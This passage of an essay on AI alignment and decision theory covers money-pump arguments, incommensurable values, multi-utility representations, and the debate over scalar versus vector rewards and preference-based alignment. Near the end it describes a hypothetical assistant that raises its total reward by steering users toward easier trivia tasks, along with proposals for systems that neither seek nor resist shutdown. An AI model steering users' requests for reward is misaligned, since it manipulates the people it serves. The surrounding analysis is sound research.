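If she reaches the third offer, she will take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer she is really choosing between B and C, and she will take B. At the first offer she is really choosing between B and keeping A for a dollar. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays. But she could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing all three offers.

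Dana could decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. This avoids the loss, but when the third offer comes she must turn down C, even though she prefers it to A and is free to take it. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. Resolute choice also doesn't help find a Markov reward, because Dana would take C over A in a single choice but keep A at the end of the sequence. Her reward function would have to depend on the offers she had refused.

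She could also refuse to deal with traders. This protects her money but doesn't make her preferences any easier to act on. Job offers and flats to rent also arrive one after another, without a trader, and if she never swaps, she keeps A even when she could have C for free.

The delivery firm's preferences violate independence, so it can be money-pumped. It starts with the careful plan and pays a dollar to replace it with the coin toss. If the coin lands on the fast plan, the firm faces a 15% risk, which is over its limit, so it pays another dollar to return to the careful plan. It ends up with the careful plan whichever way the coin lands, one or two dollars poorer. But the firm has a better reply than Dana. It can measure its average risk over both sides of the coin, even after the toss, and go ahead with the fast plan. This policy is consistent, and a firm that repeated the toss every day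 would keep its average risk at 7.5%.

The money-pump argument against incomplete preferences is weaker still. Someone who can't rank a nurse's job against a musician's might swap the first for the second, and then the second for a nurse's job with lower pay. But they don't prefer what they get in either swap, so their preferences don't require them to make both. They can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one they have already given up.

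Gustafsson finds the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but claims less for continuity. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley objects to a stronger claim, that theorems prove that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy (one worse than another available to them). The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows only which preferences can be represented by a utility function, and doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain a person's degrees of belief, not their preferences.

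A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that it defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term can cover any result showing that people who avoid some kind of self-defeating choice have some kind of coherence. This is partly a dispute about what the term means. Thornley is right that the money-pump conclusion needs more than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. It also needs premises about what people foresee, which offers they meet and whether they keep to their plans.

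These arguments best support the ban on cyclic preferences, because the only effective way to escape them is to act against one's own preference at the last step. Independence is the next best supported condition, though a person who cares about risks that didn't materialise can reasonably reject it. The cases for completeness and continuity are weaker.

Money-pump arguments do not support temporal indifference. The tourist who wants to see both the museum and the castle violates it, but has a consistent utility for every complete trip. If they maximise expected utility and remember where they have been, no sequence of offers can leave them with a certain loss. A rational person therefore need not satisfy temporal indifference, though it is convenient for engineers because it allows them to reward each step separately.

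## Whether human values can be put on one scale

The philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that people's preferences are always complete. In 1986, he gave the example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. A reward function can represent this only by giving both careers the same score.

### Why it isn't a tie

Suppose the law career now comes with slightly better pay. The person prefers it to the original law career, but still doesn't prefer it to music. Equal scores rule this out:

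$$r(\text{law}) = r(\text{music}) \;\text{ and }\; r(\text{law}^+) > r(\text{law}) \;\Rightarrow\; r(\text{law}^+) > r(\text{music})$$

If the two careers had equal scores, an extra dollar a year would make law the better choice. Unequal scores don't help, because they imply that the person preferred one of the original careers all along. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces a version about preferences to the 1950s, when Duncan Luce, who also proposed the choice axiom, credited it to Howard Raiffa.

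The trips to Paris and Rome had the same structure, and correlated errors could explain how often people chose each one. But under that explanation, each trip still has a fixed value. If Paris and Rome have the same value, Paris plus a dollar must be worth more than Rome, though by too little to notice. According to the small-improvement argument, the person doesn't have even this slight preference.

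The argument can also be used to test annotators' tie labels. When an annotator calls two replies a tie, researchers can show them a slightly better version of one. If the original replies were equal, the annotator should now prefer the improved one. If they still can't choose, the tie label was wrong, even though training on it with the usual loss would have pulled the two scores together. Most preference datasets don't include these follow-up comparisons.

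### Rival explanations

Perhaps the person does have a ranking but doesn't know it. Careers are complicated, and someone who knew how both careers would turn out might find the choice easy. Feeling torn isn't good evidence that they lack a ranking. James Griffin pointed out that a person can clearly prefer vanilla ice cream and still regret missing the chocolate, since more vanilla doesn't replace it.

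Raz concluded instead that the careers are incomparable, so that neither is better and they aren't equal either. Boot defends this reading of the argument. John Broome explains hard choices by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether law is at least as good as music. This explanation has the advantage of relying on something everyone already accepts. However, Broome's main argument against incomparability relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples.

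Chang argues that two things can be on a par, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. She thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that such a small difference in creativity can't determine whether a sculptor is comparable with Mozart. If so, every sculptor in the series is comparable with him, including Michelangelo.

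Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. If "comparable with" is vague as "heap" is, many harmless steps can add up to a false conclusion.

For an engineer, the important distinction is between ignorance and the other accounts. If the person has a ranking they don't know, one set of scores is correct, and the engineer can assign probabilities to the candidate sets and average them. On the other accounts, no single set is correct, so averaging would produce a ranking the person doesn't have. A natural alternative is to keep several rankings. On the vagueness view, each ranking is one way of making "better" precise. Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity leads to a similar set of rankings, since he says two things are on a par when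 it is rationally permissible to prefer either.

### Several utility functions at once

In 1962, Robert Aumann studied utility without the completeness axiom, which requires a person to be able to compare any two options. Abel and colleagues cite him as a critic of the axiom because it demands so much of the person. He showed that a single function can still give the higher number to whichever option a person prefers. But the function also ranks options between which the person has no preference, so nobody can tell from it which pairs those are.

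In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to keep the gaps. If preferences satisfy the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, there is a set $\mathcal U$ of utility functions such that

$$A \succeq B \iff \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(B)] \;\text{ for every } u \in \mathcal U$$

The person likes A at least as much as B exactly when every function scores A at least as high as B. They strictly prefer A if at least one function also scores it higher. If some functions score A higher and others score B higher, the person has no preference between A and B.

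Suppose law scores 5 for income and 1 for creative satisfaction, better-paid law scores 5.5 and 1, and music scores 1 and 5. The person thinks income should get between 40% and 60% of the weight, but can't narrow it down further.

| Career | Income weight 40% | Income weight 50% | Income weight 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Better-paid law | 2.8 | 3.25 | 3.7 |
| Music | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

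Better-paid law ranks above law at every weight, so the person prefers it. Music ranks above both law careers at a weight of 40% and below both at 60%, so the person has no preference between music and either of them. These are the three judgements in Raz's example. A person with a fixed weight of 50% would instead be indifferent between law and music, and would therefore prefer better-paid law to music.

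A large enough raise for the law career also decides the choice for the undecided person. Once law's income score passes 7, law beats music at every weight in the range, and if it falls below about 3.7, music always wins. The person is therefore undecided only between those two scores, and that interval shrinks as they narrow the range of weights.

A simpler approach, one of several suggested in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), would store one interval for each career. Law would get 2.6 to 3.4 and better-paid law 2.8 to 3.7. These intervals overlap, so if a person prefers an option only when its whole interval lies above the other's, they no longer prefer better-paid law. The set of functions keeps the preference for better-paid law because it compares the careers one weighting at a time.

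The set also gives an answer to a puzzle from Caspar Hare about risk. A coin toss decides which career someone gets, and they must choose between two deals:

| Deal | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| With a bonus | Law with a bonus | Music with a bonus |
| Without a bonus | Music | Law |

Taking the bonus seems obviously right. Every function in the set favours it, because both deals give an even chance of each career and only one adds something. Hare also concludes that the person should take it, even though law with a bonus isn't better than music if the coin lands heads, and music with a bonus isn't better than law if it lands tails.

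The set doesn't determine a choice between better-paid law and music. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a justified choice doesn't require a single ordering of all the options. He distinguished optimising, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, which means choosing one that isn't worse than any other. Nobody can optimise among these three careers, but a maximiser can choose either better-paid law or music, though not the original law career. Over a series of offers, the person must also remember what they have turned down, or they could end up in a worse job.

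Sen's rule may be enough for a person who could live happily with either career. It gives much less guidance for training a system, which requires deciding which of two behaviours to move the system towards. If scores on different criteria are independent, one of two randomly chosen options beats the other on every criterion half the time with two criteria, 6% of the time with five, and 0.2% with ten. Limits on the criteria's weights leave fewer pairs unranked, but someone has to set those limits.

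### The case for one number

A defender of scalar rewards can grant that people feel no preference between a career in law and one in music, because a utility function represents choices and doesn't have to describe anyone's psychology. They will still end up in one career or the other, and repeated choices of this kind set a rate of exchange between the values involved.

Making that rate explicit helps avoid waste. Suppose a city spends $20 million on a road scheme that should save one life, but turns down schemes elsewhere that would each save a life for $2 million. It could save ten lives by spending the $20 million on those schemes instead. The city can avoid this kind of waste only by valuing a life at roughly the same amount in every decision. Officials who say that lives and money are incommensurable still have to make these decisions when they approve a budget.

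Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) offer another argument, based on training, in *Reward is enough*. They propose that maximising a reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and found it very hard to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together because each one helped it win. Silver and colleagues also say that a scalar reward can represent conflicting goals, as a weighted combination of objectives, and attitudes to risk. They regard reinforcement learning with several objectives as a special case that doesn't usually generalise.

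In *Reward is Enough*, Silver and colleagues argue about how abilities arise. They distinguish this argument from the reward hypothesis, which says that rewards can express all goals. They suggest that rewarding a system for collecting round pebbles could make it intelligent. If so, a system's intelligence is no evidence that its reward matches what people value. McGill University course slides based on the paper offer "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possibly better slogan.

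The claim that every decision settles a trade-off is also weaker for choices like Raz's. If both careers were permissible, choosing law doesn't show that it was worth more, any more than a coin toss would. Chang thinks that people can then create a new reason for one option by committing to it. An engineer who fits a reward to the choice would instead conclude that the person had valued law more from the start.

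Raz gives another reason to doubt that choices reveal the relative value of options. People offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month usually feel insulted. A reward function fitted to their refusal would value the spouse's company above the money. But Raz denies that the spouse's company is worth more, because that would make anyone who took the money unreasonable. He thinks refusing to compare the two is part of having such a relationship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That may be so, but a system that advises married people has to deal with those conventions.

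### Keeping the criteria apart

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They argue that systems should receive a vector of rewards, one for each objective, and reject the claim that scalar reward is the general case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also work for scalars, but not the other way round. Silver and colleagues could answer that a vector with a rule for ranking its values often amounts to a scalar, so each side can call the other's problem a special case of its own.

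The mathematical objection is that weighted sums can't reach some reasonable compromises, such as the even split of aid between two villages. But the worse-off village's share is also a single number, and maximizing it gives the even split, so the objection applies only to weighted sums. The difficulty returns when rewards add up over time. Suppose someone judges careers by the lower of their two scores. A year in law followed by a year in music totals (6, 6), which this person values at 6. If each year's reward is its own lower score, the total is only 2. The system would have to track both running totals to get the right answer from one number per step.

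Vamplew and colleagues also argue that no scalar can represent a lexicographic ordering, in which one objective always comes first and another only breaks ties. This is true if both objectives vary continuously. If they have a limited number of levels, a scalar can represent the ordering by giving the first objective a large enough weight. For example, if speed ranges from 0 to 999, giving each level of safety 1,000 points ranks all certain outcomes correctly. But a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing a level of safety then lowers the expected score by only 0.1 points, so the system would accept that risk to gain a single point of speed. A larger weight reduces the risk the system will accept but doesn't eliminate it. This is a fault only if someone gives safety absolute priority, which people don't do when they cross a busy road to buy coffee.

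Their evidence from biology is less persuasive. They say the brain may convert different goals into something like a common currency, but at an exchange rate that changes, so food is worth more to an animal when it is hungry. A scalar reward can handle this if the state includes hunger.

The practical case for vector rewards is easier to check than the biological one. Suppose a self-driving car has two routes. One saves 10 minutes and carries 2 units of expected harm, and the other saves 6 minutes with no harm. If each unit of harm cancels one minute saved, the totals are 8 and 6, and the car takes the faster route. If its overseers later decide that harm should count three times as much, the totals become 4 and 6, and the car should take the safer route. A system that has learned both components can apply the new weight and switch at once, which is impossible for a system that has learned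 only the totals. The separate components also show which trade-off the system made, while a single reward shows only that the chosen action scored highest.

This flexibility requires a great deal of computation when there are many objectives. The scheme that Vamplew and colleagues recommend computes the best policies for every possible way of combining the objectives, then selects one and revises the selection after people review the results. They also accept that the system needs some mechanism for making trade-offs, such as a utility function. Vector rewards delay the choice of exchange rate and make it visible, but the system still needs an exchange rate or some other rule in order to act.

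### Preferences without reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against an assumption shared by both sides of that dispute, that engineers should start from people's preferences. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People construct their preferences from reasons, which draw on concepts such as honesty, health and beauty. Philosophers call these concepts thick because they both describe and evaluate.

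The reasons behind a preference matter when a system is used on new cases. Suppose two annotators prefer the same reply, one because it is honest and the other because it is short. Their labels are identical, so no one could tell from them that the annotators will disagree if the next honest reply is long.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that treating honesty and brevity as features, and learning a weight for each from many comparisons, helps but doesn't go far enough. Deciding whether a research paper is novel means comparing it with everything already known in its field, and deciding whether an action was helpful means working out what the other person was trying to do. They propose modelling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options under each concept. They then combine the evaluations where they can, which can leave some pairs of options unranked. Finally, they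 decide.

A large neural network may learn to recognise complex concepts such as novelty or helpfulness, so their complexity is not a decisive objection to reward models. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that language models seem to approximate the meaning of many such concepts. Their stronger objection is that the final score doesn't show which concepts produced it, or whether the person would endorse the way the model combined them.

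People's preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for them. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them, so someone living under oppression may stop wanting what they can't have. People's answers also depend on which kind of preference an engineer asks about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. In their example, most say yes, but some of those users might say no if asked whether the chatbot should write them, all things considered.

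For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They also worry that replacing human annotators with language models will leave people fewer ways to contest the values a system learns. Their sample probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences, because they drew it from papers that cite four well-known works on training with human feedback, including those by Christiano and colleagues and the InstructGPT team. It also stops in 2024. The study shows that researchers often don't defend the step from preferences to values, but it doesn't show that the step fails.

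### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. They argue that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless rather than report what they want for themselves. On this view, their answers are evidence about a standard, and there is no hidden personal reward to recover.

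They accept scalar rewards for limited tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving homework problems, where they think people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other. The trips to Paris and Rome suggest that people can't always rank their options even when planning travel, but it matters little which of two good holidays an assistant books.

A system that handles many tasks and adds up its rewards across them can gain by influencing which tasks users ask for. If an assistant earns 0.9 per reply for answering trivia questions and 0.5 for fixing software, it can raise its total by steering users towards trivia. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system deliberately incomplete preferences. It would rank outcomes that involve the same tasks at the same times but have no preference between outcomes with different tasks, so it would have no reason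 to influence users' requests. They adapt this idea from Thornley's work on systems that neither seek nor resist being shut down, and say that nobody yet knows how to build systems with such preferences at scale.

They suggest holding general-purpose assistants to the standard of a good assistant. When someone faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps them understand the options and leaves the decision to them, without pretending to know which option is best.

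A scalar reward can represent this standard well. Suppose annotators judge replies to the person torn between law and music. They give 2 to a reply that recommends law, 2 to one that recommends music, and 5 to one that explains what each career involves and asks what matters most to the person. These scores can stay the same if law's pay rises slightly. The scale applies to the replies, so the careers don't need a common scale. This supports the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, but it also makes incommensurable values a weaker objection to scoring replies than to scoring lives.

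The standard itself still contains conflicts. A good assistant should be honest and kind, and respect both its user's wishes and other people's interests. One reply might score 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while another scores 1 for helpfulness and 5 for safety. Choosing between them is like choosing between law and music. The methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider promising include forms of RLHF, which would turn these conflicts into a single score.

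Negotiating the standard doesn't remove the trade-offs either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, however many users would enjoy them. A veto gives one group's claim strict priority, so negotiators would still have to decide whether it covers a single borrowed sentence and what to do when two groups' vetoes conflict.

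Leaving the decision to a person also takes time, which a system that acts in the world may not have. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damaged products and lost production. If the system can't reach anyone responsible, it might shut the factory down safely. But if the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act immediately, and people can only review afterwards whether it made the trade-off they would have wanted.
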